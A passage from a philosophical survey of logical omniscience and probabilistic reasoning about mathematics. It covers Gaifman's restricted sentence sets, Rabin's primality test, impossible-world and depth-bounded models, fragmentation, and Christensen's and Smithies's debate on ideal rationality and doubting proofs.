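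The version restricted to S requires less of the agent, but it can allow an obvious inconsistency. Suppose the solver has three candidates for a cell, 2, 4 and 7, and knows that no two of them can both be right. Her S contains the three candidates, the statements that rule out each pair, and the compounds "2 or 4", "4 or 7" and "2 or 7". She has a credence of 0.5 in each candidate and 1 in each of these compounds. Condition (IV) holds every time it applies, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and no condition applies to all three candidates together because S doesn't contain "2 or 4 or 7". But a bookmaker could sell her a ticket on each candidate for 50 cents, and she would pay $1.50 for three tickets of which at most one can pay a dollar.

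If the agent has credences in all the compounds, she must have one in "2 or 4 or 7". That credence would have to be 1.5, so her credences violate the axioms. This version also makes conditionalization easier, because P(h given e) requires a credence in "h and e", which S alone may not contain. But the agent must then be certain of every tautology built from the sentences in S, as Garber's agent must be for her local language.

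In both versions, a reasoner can have different credences in the two sentences about spies. Their equivalence depends on the meaning of "nobody" and "no", so adding compounds of the two sentences does not supply the missing lines of the proof.

### Ten tests for a prime

Gaifman's main example of evidence for a mathematical statement is a test for prime numbers. Rabin (1980), in *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality*, showed how a computer can test a very large number n quickly by using random choices. The computer picks a random number b between 1 and n and looks for two signs that n is composite (a product of smaller numbers). One sign is that b^(n − 1) leaves a remainder other than 1 when divided by n, which never happens if n is prime. For example, 2^14 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15, so we know that 15 is composite without having found its factors.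 The computer uses the other sign to detect composite numbers that can pass the remainder check for nearly every b.

A number that shows either sign is certainly composite. Rabin proved that for any composite n above 4, at least three quarters of the choices of b produce one of the signs. Such a number therefore passes a single test with probability at most 1/4, and ten independent tests with probability at most 4^−10, or about one in a million.

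A composite number has a 4^−10 chance of passing the test ten times. The probability that a number is composite, given that it has passed ten times, also depends on how common primes are among the numbers being tested.

Suppose someone picks a number at random from a million numbers, of which 1,000 are prime. Her prior, or credence before any test, that the number is prime is 1/1000. The table shows the worst case, in which every composite number passes each test with probability exactly 1/4.

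| Tests passed | Primes remaining | Composites expected to remain | Credence that the number is prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 249,750 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 976 | 0.506 |
| 10 | 1,000 | about 1 | 0.99905 |

Each pass multiplies the odds in favour of a prime by at least four. A composite number has less than one chance in a thousand of passing five tests, but when the prior odds of a prime are 1 to 999, a number that has passed five is still almost as likely to be composite as prime. Ten passes raise the odds to about 1,050 to 1, so the credence that the number is prime is greater than 1 − 2^−10, which is about 0.99902. A prior above 1/1000 gives a still higher credence, so she needs only a lower limit on the share of primes.

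The same point had come up in cryptography, where programs generate large primes by testing random numbers until one passes. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that if we certified a billion primes with 25 tests each, we should expect less than one millionth of a mistake. Beauchemin, Brassard and colleagues (1988), in *The Generation of Random Numbers That Are Probably Prime*, accepted Knuth's figure but rejected the obvious argument for it, multiplying a billion by 4^−25. If the test erred a quarter of the time on every composite number, the expected number of mistakes could be much larger than this product. It would be about 138 times larger for random odd numbers of about 400 binary digits, of which one in 139 is prime.

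Knuth's figure is right because the test usually does much better than its guarantee. The guarantee is nearly exact for some numbers. Rabin reports, for example, that only 75.13% of the choices of b show that 652,969,351 is composite. But for 42,799 (127 × 337), Beauchemin and colleagues count only 880 choices that fail to show it, or about 2%. The credences in the table are therefore lower limits, and usually very cautious ones.

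### From a random number to 2^400 − 593

The calculation so far applies to a randomly chosen number. Rabin and Vaughan Pratt, who programmed the test, instead searched downwards from 2^400, and the test identified 2^400 − 593 as the largest prime below 2^400. How confident should they have been that this particular number was prime?

Rabin thought the question was misconceived. He argued that the figure of 1 − 2^−100 for 50 tests describes the procedure, which makes on average no more than one mistake in 2^100 applications, even if we apply it to the same number every time. He rejected the claim that a number is prime with at least that probability after 50 tests, calling it "nonsensical since n is either prime or not".

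Gaifman can accept this description of the procedure and still ask for a credence. A coin that has landed under a cup is also either heads or tails, and we give heads a credence of 1/2. To get from the random number to the named one, he compares numbers to stones. In a heap of a million stones, 1,000 contain a certain mineral. A laboratory test always recognizes the mineral but also passes each of the other stones with a probability of 1/4. The table then applies to stones as it does to numbers. If someone points to one stone and says that it has passed ten tests, we should be 99.9% confident that it contains the mineral, even though it either does or doesn't, provided we know nothing else that sets it apart from the rest of the heap.

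The parallel is imperfect because the name "2^400 − 593" determines whether the number is prime, while a stone's label doesn't determine its contents. An agent who knew every consequence of the axioms of arithmetic would therefore learn nothing from the tests. But an agent limited to S can't use this difference if S contains no local proof that the number is prime or that it isn't. That agent can treat the number as one of many in its range, as the laboratory treats a stone.

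By the prime number theorem, about one in 277 numbers close to 2^400 is prime. With this as the prior, ten passes give a credence of about 0.9997. Because the number is odd, we can improve the prior by considering only odd numbers, of which one in 139 is prime. The number is also not divisible by 3 or 5, which raises the share to about one in 74. Gaifman and Snir had proved that any prior definable in the languages they studied gives zero credence to some pattern that is also definable there. This example, however, needs only a rough lower limit on the prior, since every figure from 1/277 to 1/74 is well above 1/1000.

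### How much the agent ought to consider

An agent who stopped at one in 277 would have ignored the fact that the number is odd, which is hard to excuse. The principle of total evidence, which Bayesians usually trace to Rudolf Carnap, requires us to base our credences on all the evidence we have. Applied literally to mathematics, it would bring back logical omniscience, since every theorem follows from axioms the agent already has. In Gaifman's version, the agent should bring in further information, including the results of deductions, when doing so takes little enough effort. Checking whether 2^400 − 593 is odd takes almost no effort, so the agent ought to do it. In 1980, fully proving that the number is prime took much more work than running ten more tests.

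The principle's requirements change with technology. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a method that determines with certainty whether any number is prime, in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the number's length. The online reference page *Primality* notes that this method is too slow to be the method of choice, but other methods can now easily prove that a number the size of 2^400 − 593, which has 121 digits, is prime. Someone with a lot at stake on whether 2^400 − 593 is prime now has little excuse for relying on ten random tests.

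The cost-limited principle is also the proposal's only guide to choosing S. The choice matters a great deal because an agent can keep a credence of 0.5 in an unwelcome conclusion by leaving one line of every proof out of S. We can criticize the agent if adding the line would have taken little effort. But the agent has to think of the line before it can know that the line is worth adding, and there may be very many other candidates that lead nowhere. An outside observer who knows the proof can see which line is missing much more easily than the agent can.

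### What happens when S grows

An agent who treats 2^91 − 1 as a typical number of its size will have a credence of about 1/63 that it is prime. When the agent then realizes that 91 is 7 × 13, and that 2^7 − 1, which is 127, must therefore divide 2^91 − 1, the credence drops to 0.

Gaifman's agent cannot conditionalize on "127 divides 2^91 − 1", because the sentence was not in S and so had no earlier credence. The agent instead starts again with a larger set, and nothing in conditions (I) to (IV) connects the new credences with the old ones. Gaifman accepts this, holding that subjective probabilities depend on a context and that a discovery can change the context abruptly.

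The agent can sometimes conditionalize if it has credences in all the compounds. Suppose the agent in the spy example gives a credence of 0.3 to both sentences being true, 0.4 to only the first, 0.1 to only the second and 0.2 to neither, so that the two sentences have credences of 0.7 and 0.4. When it discovers that they are equivalent, it can discard the cases where only one is true, which leaves a credence of 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, in both. But it is not required to do this, and could instead decide that 0.7 was a careful judgment and 0.4 a careless one, and set both to 0.7.

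This freedom has some advantages, since a person who notices a new connection often rethinks the whole problem. But it also means the account doesn't rule out rethinking badly. An agent could lower its credence in a conjecture in response to each new lemma that supports it, and would break no rule as long as it met the four conditions each time.

### Is deductive ignorance a defect?

Under Gaifman's theory, the agent with a credence of 0.9997 has done nothing wrong. The philosopher Isaac Levi, Gaifman's colleague at Columbia University, would disagree. In Levi's view, anyone who fully believes something is committed to believing everything that follows from it.

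Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, gives the example of Jones, who is certain that Bill is Joe's father and then learns that Joe is married to Sue. Jones is now committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, whether or not he has worked this out. When he does work it out, he gets better at meeting his existing commitments but acquires no new one. Levi recognizes that people fall short of their commitments because of limited memory, limited computing capacity or emotional disturbance, but he holds that they are still obliged to take steps to improve.

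On this view, anyone who fully believes the axioms of arithmetic is committed to whatever those axioms imply about 2^400 − 593. Levi's conditions on probability require a credence of 1 in every consequence of a person's full beliefs, so a credence of 0.9997 in such a consequence is a failure, even if an understandable one.

Levi has to explain why ignorance of logic is a failing when ignorance of physics is not. Gottlob Frege held that logic governs how we ought to think because logic is true and we ought to believe what is true. In *The logic of full belief* (1997), Levi objects that this would also oblige us to believe the true laws of physics, including those nobody has discovered. He agrees with Ramsey that undertaking to believe whatever is true is futile. Levi instead distinguishes the two cases by what a person is committed to. Jones is committed to believing that Bill is a father-in-law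 because he has accepted the two facts that make it so, whereas he has accepted nothing that commits him to the undiscovered laws of physics.

Gaifman criticizes this chapter and denies that deductive ignorance is a defect. A person who doesn't know whether a large number is prime lacks information, and so does a person who doesn't know what is inside a stone. Both can sensibly estimate a probability, run a test and revise the estimate. If the person with the stone is reasoning well, it is hard to see what the person with the number is doing wrong. Garber had made much the same argument.

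Levi's view is more convincing about Jones and Gaifman's about the prime, but Gaifman's theory can account for both. Once "Bill is Sue's father-in-law" is in S with the facts that imply it, Jones has to be certain of it and has no good excuse for doubt. The prime number is different because many lines of the proof are missing, and in 1980 they took a lot of work to find. Levi can say that the obligation to improve is weaker when improvement is harder, but he would then be weighing how much work deductions take, much as Gaifman does.

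In *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, Olsson (2006) objects that a theory of changing commitments is empty unless taking on a commitment makes a person at least somewhat more likely to fulfil it. He is criticizing Levi's use of commitments to answer philosophers who think that we have no control over what we believe, but the objection also applies here. Olsson's condition holds for Jones, who will probably realize that Bill is a father-in-law if anyone asks. It is much less plausible for the 10^100th digit of π. People who accept the definition of π are committed to the right digit, in Levi's sense, but accepting the definition doesn't make them any more likely to believe in that digit than in the other nine.

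Levi could answer that he never meant to describe how people get from one set of beliefs to another. He compares his theory to economic models that describe a market in equilibrium before and after a change, but not the adjustment in between. He also says he uses the ideal as a standard for improving performance, since he thinks it predicts behaviour poorly. But someone deciding whether to use 2^400 − 593 in a cipher has to act before she has finished the mathematics. Levi's theory gives her only the credence she would have if she had finished it, while Gaifman's gives her one she can calculate from the tests she has run.

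## Limits on how many inferences the agent makes

Gaifman's agent has to find every proof that fits inside its finite set of sentences. Other philosophers and logicians instead limit how many inferences an agent can make or how many temporary assumptions it can hold at once. Much of this work builds on an idea that the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka published in 1975.

### Worlds where a theorem is false

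In the standard model of belief, a person believes a sentence if it is true in every possible world she has not ruled out. Whatever follows from the sentence is also true in those worlds, so she believes all its consequences. Hintikka added impossible worlds, which logic excludes but which look possible to her, and Veikko Rantala took up the idea in 1982. Someone can then believe the axioms of arithmetic without believing Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, even if the axioms entail it. She has not ruled out a world where the axioms are true and the conjecture isn't.

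Cozic (2005), in *Impossible states at work*, attaches probabilities to such worlds. His example has four ordinary states, one for each combination of sunny or not and windy or not, each with a weight of 1/8. A fifth state, with a weight of 1/2, makes "it is sunny" true but "it is sunny or windy" false. The agent's credence in a sentence is the total weight of the states where it is true, so her credence is 3/4 in "sunny" but only 3/8 in "sunny or windy". When she learns that the first sentence implies the second, she discards the fifth state and conditionalizes. Each remaining state then has a weight of 1/4, so her credence is 1/2 in "sunny" and 3/4 in "sunny or windy".

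The new credences obey logic, but the agent has become much less confident of sunshine after noticing something trivial about the word "or", because half the weight was on a state that made "sunny" true. The model doesn't limit where the weight may go, so it allows strange reactions to a proof as well as sensible ones.

Cozic also applies the model to choices. In a simpler version of his insurance example, two policies offer the same cover. One costs $400 and the other costs 17% of $2,300, which is $391. A buyer who has not done the multiplication may fail to rule out states where the second policy costs as much as $420. If she judges each policy by its worst outcome, she buys the first and wastes $9. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, had earlier shown how to derive the states themselves from an agent's preferences. His conditions are very weak, so they rule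 out less behaviour than stronger ones would.

Cozic acknowledges two limitations. Impossible states can describe an imperfect reasoner, but they don't provide a theory of what real reasoners are like. His agent also works out flawlessly which act her choice rule recommends, however confused she is about the price of a policy.

If any list of sentences counts as a world, the model permits every possible mistake, just like a theory with no logical requirements. The model also assigns probabilities to propositions, or sets of worlds, that no sentence expresses. For example, three sentences give eight worlds, one for each list, and 256 sets of worlds. All 256 sets have probabilities, but only three of them contain exactly the worlds where a particular sentence is true. Elliott (2019) argues in *Impossible worlds and partial belief* that, under weak assumptions, most propositions in such models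 are inexpressible.

### Why a little logic becomes all of it

The obvious remedy is to admit only worlds that are closed under easy inferences, such as modus ponens, the step from A and "if A then B" to B. Suppose a world is closed under one application of modus ponens and contains p₁, "if p₁ then p₂", "if p₂ then p₃" and so on up to "if p₉₉ then p₁₀₀". It must contain p₂, so it must also contain p₃, and so on up to p₁₀₀. A world that is closed under one application is therefore closed under any number, because the rule also applies to the sentences it adds. The same is true of a set of beliefs.

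In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring extend the point to any set of easy steps that combine into longer proofs. Using a weaker logic doesn't help. For example, if all worlds obey intuitionistic logic, which does not accept every sentence of the form "A or not A", the agent is still omniscient about that logic, and people are not.

Excluding only the worlds that are obviously inconsistent seems a more modest aim. Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, calls a set of sentences blatantly inconsistent if at most one application of a rule exposes a contradiction in it, and subtly inconsistent if exposing one takes longer. The set {A, if A then B, not B} is blatantly inconsistent. The set {A, B, if A then (if B then C), not C} is subtly inconsistent, because it takes two applications of modus ponens to reach C. Bjerring proves that no collection of worlds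 can meet three conditions at once:

- Some of the worlds are impossible.
- Every world is complete, which means that for each sentence it contains either the sentence or its negation.
- None of the worlds is blatantly inconsistent.

The subtle example shows how the proof works. A complete world containing those four sentences must also contain either "if B then C" or its negation. If it contains "if B then C", one application of modus ponens to B gives C, which contradicts "not C". If it contains the negation, one application to A gives "if B then C", which contradicts the negation. So the inconsistency becomes blatant once the world is complete.

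A complete list is consistent if every "not" and every "if" on it agrees with the truth values of its parts. An inconsistent complete list therefore has at least one "not" or "if" that disagrees with its parts, and one inference is enough to expose the error. The proof covers propositional logic. It uses a rule for inferring both A and "not B" from "not (if A then B)" in one step. With more ordinary rules, exposing the error would still take only a few steps.

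The solution is to allow incomplete worlds, which can contain the four sentences but omit "if B then C". Gaifman's finite set can also omit that sentence. Bjerring doesn't rule this out, but points out that worlds can be too incomplete. A competent person should not treat a world as possible if it contains "A and B" but omits A.

### Counting inferences

Skipper and Bjerring allow every world, including logically impossible ones, and describe the agent's competence by the inferences she can make next. They choose a set of rules and a number n, and say that A n-entails B if at most n applications of the rules lead from A to B. This relation is not transitive, like the capped proofs that Gaifman rejected, but that is harmless here because the agent's beliefs need not be closed under n-entailment.

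An n-expansion of an impossible world contains everything in the original, plus any selection of the sentences that can be inferred from it in n steps. When the agent reasons for n steps, she replaces each impossible world she has left open with one of its n-expansions, which keeps the original's weight. If A n-entails B and her credence in A is x, then some n-step process will give her a credence of at least x in B. She can also become certain of any tautology provable in n steps or fewer.

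The sudoku solver can serve as an illustration. Suppose she is certain of three sentences:

1. The corner is a 4 or a 7.
2. There is a 4 further down the column.
3. If there is a 4 further down the column, the corner is not a 4.

She has left open two worlds, each with weight 0.5. Both contain all three sentences, but one adds "the corner is a 4" and the other adds "the corner is a 7". She first infers from sentences 2 and 3 that the corner is not a 4. She then infers from that result and sentence 1 that it is a 7.

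| Sentence | Credence now | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corner is not a 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The corner is a 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The corner is a 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Her credence in the 7 rises to 1, as the theorem implies. But her credence in the 4 is still 0.5, because an expansion only adds sentences to a world, and the definitions never remove a world. On this model, reasoning alone cannot lower her credence in any such sentence. Someone who discovered that 127 divides 2^91 − 1 would become certain that the number is not prime but keep her old credence of 1/63 that it is. This looks like a serious problem, though one could probably fix it by borrowing from Cozic and discarding any world that contains both a sentence and its negation. In the example, that would leave only the world with the 7 after the first step.

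The model also needs a new definition of P(h given e), since a world can contain h and e without containing "h and e". Skipper and Bjerring define it as the weight of the worlds that contain both sentences divided by the weight of the worlds that contain e, and Bayes' theorem still follows.

Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that this framework describes what agents can infer but not what they should infer. Kelly, for example, could conclude in one step that she is in danger from the bear, but nothing in the framework requires her to take that step. Skipper and Bjerring reply with Harman's warning against cluttering the mind with trivialities. In their view, a formal theory doesn't have to specify which inferences to draw, just as it doesn't have to specify which evidence to collect. This division of labour is reasonable, but it means the framework cannot explain what is wrong with Kelly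 if she fails to conclude that she is in danger.

The number n also measures only the length of a proof, not how hard the proof is to find. Suppose a theorem has a ten-step proof and 20 inferences are available at each step. There are then about ten trillion possible ten-step sequences, and only a few of them may reach the theorem, but the framework still counts it as within reach of anyone who can take ten steps. Skipper and Bjerring do say that a measure based on time or neural activity could replace n.

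### Counting assumptions

A problem can be hard even if solving it takes few steps. In a puzzle by the computer scientist Hector Levesque, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Baldi and Hosni (2022), in *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability*, cite a finding that over 80% of people get this wrong, mostly by answering that it cannot be determined. The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. Each case is easy, but the solver has to suppose something the puzzle doesn't state.

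Marcello D'Agostino and other logicians have developed depth-bounded logics, which measure a deduction by how many such suppositions it nests inside one another. At depth 0, a conclusion follows from some premises if we can reach it by simple rules, such as the step from "A or B" and "not A" to B, without supposing anything. At depth k, a conclusion follows if, for some sentence c that is part of the premises or the conclusion, it follows at depth k − 1 both when we add c to the premises and when we add "not c". The answer to Levesque's puzzle follows at depth 1. As the depth increases, these logics approach classical logic. At each fixed depth, the time an algorithm needs to check whether a conclusion follows grows only as a power of the problem's size.

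Depth 0 allows any number of steps, so the whole chain from p₁ to p₁₀₀ is a depth-0 deduction. Yet an agent who accepts every depth-0 consequence of her beliefs does not become logically omniscient, because depth 0 has no axioms. Even "p or not p" does not follow without premises. Her information can also include neither a sentence nor its negation, so Bjerring's theorem doesn't apply. At depth 1, however, every axiom of one common textbook system for propositional logic follows without premises. An agent who had to accept all depth-1 consequences of her beliefs, and then all depth-1 consequences of those, would therefore have to accept every tautology.

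Baldi and Hosni avoid this by having the agent fix her suppositions in advance. She divides a weight of 1 among the sentences for which her evidence supplies probabilities. She then splits each sentence into two cases, by supposing some further sentence or its negation, and divides that sentence's weight between them. She can repeat this up to k times. Her degree of belief in h at depth k, written Bₖ(h), is the total weight of the consistent-looking cases from which h follows at depth 0.

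The main example is an urn made famous by Daniel Ellsberg. One third of the balls are red, and the rest are yellow or green in unknown proportions.

| Colour of the ball drawn | Belief at depth 0 | Belief at depth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Yellow | 0 | 1/3 |
| Green | 0 | 1/3 |
| Yellow or green | 2/3 | 2/3 |

At depth 0, the agent has a belief of 2/3 in "yellow or green" and 0 in each colour. These beliefs break the addition rule but match her evidence. At depth 1, she supposes that the ball is yellow, then that it isn't, and divides the 2/3 between the two cases. The table shows an equal division, but she could also choose 1/2 and 1/6.

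In Levesque's puzzle, her belief that a married person is looking at an unmarried one is 0 at depth 0. At depth 1 she divides the weight between Anne being married and Anne being unmarried. The answer is yes in both cases, so her belief is 1 however she divides it. She can therefore use the same operation to make a deduction or to record a guess, and logic could require only the deduction of her.

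Baldi and Hosni prove that every probability function is the limit of such a sequence of belief functions. With n basic sentences, a sequence can reach the exact probabilities by depth n. Conversely, a sequence that eventually settles every sentence has a probability function as its limit. They also show that at any fixed depth an algorithm can efficiently check whether some belief function meets a set of constraints, if the agent makes the same suppositions in every branch of her inquiry and uses only parts of the sentences she was given. The classical version of this task is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method for it, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. But their bound on the number of arrangements to check grows quickly with depth. At depth k, it is the number of available sentences raised to the power 2ᵏ − 1. With 50 sentences, the bound is 50 at depth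 1, 125,000 at depth 2 and about 780 billion at depth 3.

They assume there are no cases that are contradictory but do not look contradictory at depth 0, because the agent would later have to take weight away from such a case and redistribute it. They regard this assumption as a technical convenience, but it matters a great deal for logical ignorance. Suppose the sudoku is hard enough that refuting the 4 takes a further supposition. The assumption then excludes the case "the clues are right and the corner is a 4", so the solver cannot give it half her weight. She can express that she doesn't know by having a belief of 0 in each digit, but she cannot consider the digits equally likely, which Hacking's weakened axioms allow.

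### Information the agent already has

Schwarz doubts that impossible worlds capture what goes wrong when someone misses a consequence. He once explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b equals 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b), and 9a is divisible by 3. Schwarz says that she already knew every fact in this explanation, and that it only helped her make that knowledge explicit.

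Schwarz makes the same point about chess. A player moves a piece and fails to see that it allows checkmate in two moves. She knows where her opponent's bishop can go, and she would recognize each threat if someone pointed it out. Schwarz asks which impossible situation she is supposed to have considered possible. It could be one where the bishop can't move or one where its move is no threat, but no answer is plausible. A defender of incomplete worlds can reply that the player's worlds include the rules and the position but leave the checkmate unspecified, so there is no such situation to describe. But this reply only restates that she missed it. On Schwarz's view, she has the information but fails to access it, and a good model would have to represent how agents store and retrieve information.

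Fragmentation models come closer to this. Someone may use the word "dreamt" every week and still be unable to think of an English word that ends in "mt". In *Fragmentation and Information Access*, Elga and Rayo represent a state of mind as an access table, which lists the information a person has available for each purpose. "Dreamt" is available to her for understanding a sentence but not for finding a word that ends in "mt". When she finally thinks of it, a word she already knew becomes available for a new purpose.

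Elga and Rayo's theory of fragmented credences also covers the question that Skipper and Bjerring set aside. In their theory, a person chooses what to attend to at each point in a train of thought by maximizing expected utility. They conclude that rationality requires ordinary people to be logically competent, and often to think in ways that make their state of mind more unified, but not to be logically omniscient. A chess player who moves without looking at an obvious reply can therefore be irrational, if looking would have taken her little effort and the game matters to her.

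Schwarz finds fragmentation more promising than impossible worlds but still too crude. People can usually combine two or three relevant facts and act on the result, but fail with seven or eight, and he knows of no fragmentation model that explains the difference. An access table could record the difference in separate entries for short and long combinations, but it would not explain why the entries differ. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* similarly distinguishes fragmentation from an approach based on how people process representations. Schwarz suggests that retrieval may fail because the information is in the wrong format, because the mind has indexed it badly, or for many other reasons. He would like a model that allows for such failures without describing the agent's cognitive machinery in detail, but he is not sure one exists.

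## Coherence as an ideal and measures of falling short of it

Hacking, Garber, Gaifman and the others who limit what an agent must infer adjust the standard to fit the reasoner. Many Bayesians prefer to keep the axioms unchanged and accept that everyone falls short of them, as everyone falls short of perfect fairness. On this view, the sudoku solver is not fully rational, but she comes much closer than someone who is confident both that it is raining and that it is not. Defenders of this view need to explain why the ideal includes certainty about logic, and they need a way to measure how far a person is from it.

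### Why logic and not everything else

Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, distinguishes two ways to defend an unrealistic requirement such as logical omniscience. A Bayesian could accept the requirement as a false assumption that makes the mathematics easier, just as ecologists often model the size of an animal population as a continuous quantity although they know that animals come in whole numbers. Smithies instead claims that the requirement is true, and that an ideally rational person would be certain of every logical truth.

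The philosopher Richard Foley objected that someone who knew every empirical fact would also be in an ideal position, yet nobody calls ordinary ignorance of fact irrational. Smithies replies with a version of Descartes' demon. A demon who gives someone false experiences of the outside world can cause her to form many false beliefs while she still reasons well. But the demon could also make it seem to her that contradictions are true, or that a conjunction can be false when both its parts are true. If she believes these things because they seem true, the demon has damaged her reasoning.

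Smithies explains the difference by where justification comes from. Experience justifies beliefs about the world, but it can mislead. The logical facts themselves justify beliefs about logic, whether or not anyone has noticed them. Everyone therefore has conclusive justification for every logical truth, and a person who lacks a proof has this justification but has not managed to use it.

The demon example is persuasive about elementary logic, but the ideal also covers theorems whose proofs nobody could read. To extend the case to these theorems, Smithies adopts an argument from Christensen's 2004 book *Putting Logic in Its Place*. Kelly, who fails to conclude that she is in danger from the bear, has not respected the logical relations among her beliefs. Removing every mistake of this kind would, in the limit, make a reasoner logically omniscient, whereas removing every bad response to evidence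 would not give her knowledge of every fact.

Dogramaci thinks this generalizes too quickly from Kelly. Someone who follows every norm of rationality perfectly need not have unlimited memory or speed, because "calculate faster" is not a norm of rationality. We can imagine someone who counts jellybeans with ideal speed and never tires, but nobody ought to be like that. Christensen had compared ideal rationality to perfect chess, which we understand even though no human can play it. Dogramaci answers that a chess player has to move when her turn comes, while a believer can usually decline to form an opinion. This is a good answer for most theorems, but it doesn't cover Savage's bettor, who has to name a digit of π before she has computed it.

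A more familiar objection is that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. Smithies points out that people with Capgras delusion cannot stop believing that an impostor has replaced their husband or wife, yet we still call the belief irrational. He therefore separates ordinary standards of rationality, which allow for human limits, from ideal ones, which do not. The distinction seems fair, since nobody blames a mathematician for giving an open conjecture a credence of 0.6.

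### Doubting a theorem after proving it

Apart from human limits, the ideal faces a harder problem, which is that obeying the axioms can seem to make a person less rational. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, gives an example in which he proves a theorem T and checks the proof several times. The axioms require him to have a credence of 1 in T. But he has made mistakes balancing his checkbook even after going over the figures repeatedly, and he would not bet his house against a nickel that the proof is right. If there is any chance that a slip has led him to believe T when it is false, his credence in T should be below 1.

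He then greatly strengthens the reason for doubt. A trusted colleague tells him that an acquaintance has been putting a drug in people's coffee. It causes reasoning errors in 99% of those who take it, and they notice nothing except sweaty palms. His palms are sweating. Suppose that people affected by the drug reach false conclusions half the time and that immune people are always right. His credence in T should then be about 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5, or 0.505. In fact, he is immune and the proof is correct.

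He would be irrational to dismiss the colleague's warning even if his proof is correct, though Christensen grants that someone with a correct proof is in a better position than someone with a faulty one. He could argue that the proof establishes T, that T rules out his being mistaken about it, and that he can therefore ignore the colleague, but everyone affected by the drug could make the same argument.

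His error about T also makes his credences in other claims incoherent. Let C be any ordinary claim, such as that it will rain, and suppose his credence is 0.5 in C and 0.01 in "not T". Because "not T" is a contradiction, "C or not T" is logically equivalent to C, so it should also get 0.5. But a contradiction is incompatible with every claim, so by the addition rule "C or not T" should get 0.51. Any credence he gives it violates at least one of these two requirements.

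This can affect even an ideal reasoner, because a reasoner who never makes mistakes may still not be certain of that. Whether a reasoner's faculties work properly is an empirical question, and even a perfect record so far doesn't rule out a first mistake today.

Jordan Howard Sobel argued that an ideal intellect would be certain of its own coherence, partly because doubting it costs money. A coherent agent with a slight doubt will accept a bet in which it pays a dollar if it is coherent and collects a large enough sum if it is not. Since it is coherent, it loses the dollar. Christensen answers that this is not a Dutch book, because the loss is not guaranteed by logic alone but depends on a contingent fact about the agent that the bookmaker happens to know.

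In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, Skipper sets out and criticizes Smithies's reply to the drug case. Smithies holds that the colleague's warning leaves the justification for T intact and only prevents ordinary people from using that justification, because they are not sensitive enough to logical facts. On his view, an ideal reasoner, who is perfectly sensitive to those facts, should respond to the warning by concluding that her proof is probably flawed while remaining certain of T.

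Skipper objects that she would have to consider herself remarkably lucky. Suppose she goes through ten such episodes, with the same 99% chance of impairment each time. On the figures above, the chance that all ten conclusions are true is about one in a thousand, yet she is certain of every one. Christensen had made a similar argument with 10,000 theorems. She cannot answer the objection by treating her certainties as evidence that she is good at proofs, because that would be like checking a fuel gauge against its own reading.

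Skipper also thinks Smithies draws too sharp a line between having justification and being able to use it. A baseball fan with strong evidence that his team will win may believe it only through wishful thinking. His belief is badly based, but nothing in his evidence stops him from basing it properly. On Smithies's account, however, the drugged logician's evidence itself makes it impossible for him to use the justification he has. Skipper admits that the link between having justification and being able to use it may have exceptions, so this objection is weaker than the one about luck, which is hard to answer.

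### Ideals that cannot all be met

Christensen concludes that three ideals conflict. A person's beliefs should respect logic, they should fit her evidence, and her confidence in a conclusion should match her opinion of how reliably she reached it. The person with the drugged coffee can satisfy any two of these, but not all three. Christensen keeps all three ideals, as scientists keep both simplicity and fit with the data although one often has to give way to the other. More coherent beliefs are still better, other things being equal, but they sometimes do worse on the other two ideals.

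Skipper raises two difficulties. First, someone who ought to buy coffee and ought to buy cake presumably ought to buy both. If requirements combine in this way, Christensen's ideals together require something that not even a perfect reasoner could do, which is worse than requiring something beyond human ability. Second, Skipper asks which ideal should take priority when they conflict. Almost everyone thinks the drugged logician should become less confident of the theorem. A theory that leaves this open is incomplete, and one that implies it seems to keep the claim that rationality requires certainty about logic only in name.

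Part of Christensen's ideal survives, however. He imagines two people who reach the same conclusion with the same confidence, one by flawless reasoning and the other by blunders. They have equally good reasons to trust themselves, but the first person's belief is more rational. If rationality depended only on their evidence about their own reliability, the two beliefs would be equally rational. Skipper could accept the example, since he suggests that logic may govern the steps a person takes in reasoning rather than the beliefs she ends up with.

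Keeping the full axioms also leaves Christensen without a rule for how much to doubt T. The figure of 0.505 did not come from conditionalizing a coherent credence in T, because a coherent agent's credence in T is 1 given any evidence, including news about drugs. Garber's method would let an agent doubt the sentence "T is true", given that she seems to have a proof. But Garber's agent must still be certain of every truth-functional tautology, and a drug can cause mistakes in a truth table as easily as in any other proof.

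### What a statistician can do about π

The statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane accept that doubt about mathematics is incoherent and ask how incoherent it is. They addressed the problem in *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012), and in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019) they distinguish three ways to answer Savage's question about the digits of π.

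One approach is to reduce the number of sentences or quantities that the axioms govern. They put Hacking, Garber and Gaifman here, along with de Finetti, whose version is the oldest. In de Finetti's theory, a person names fair prices for quantities of her own choosing. Her prices are coherent if nobody can combine bets at those prices into a sure loss for her, and they commit her only to prices for sums and multiples of what she has priced. For example, if she prices A at 60 cents and B at 70 cents, she must pay $1.30 for a ticket that pays $1 for each of the two that is true. She need not price "A and B", but if she does, the price must be between 30 and 60 cents.

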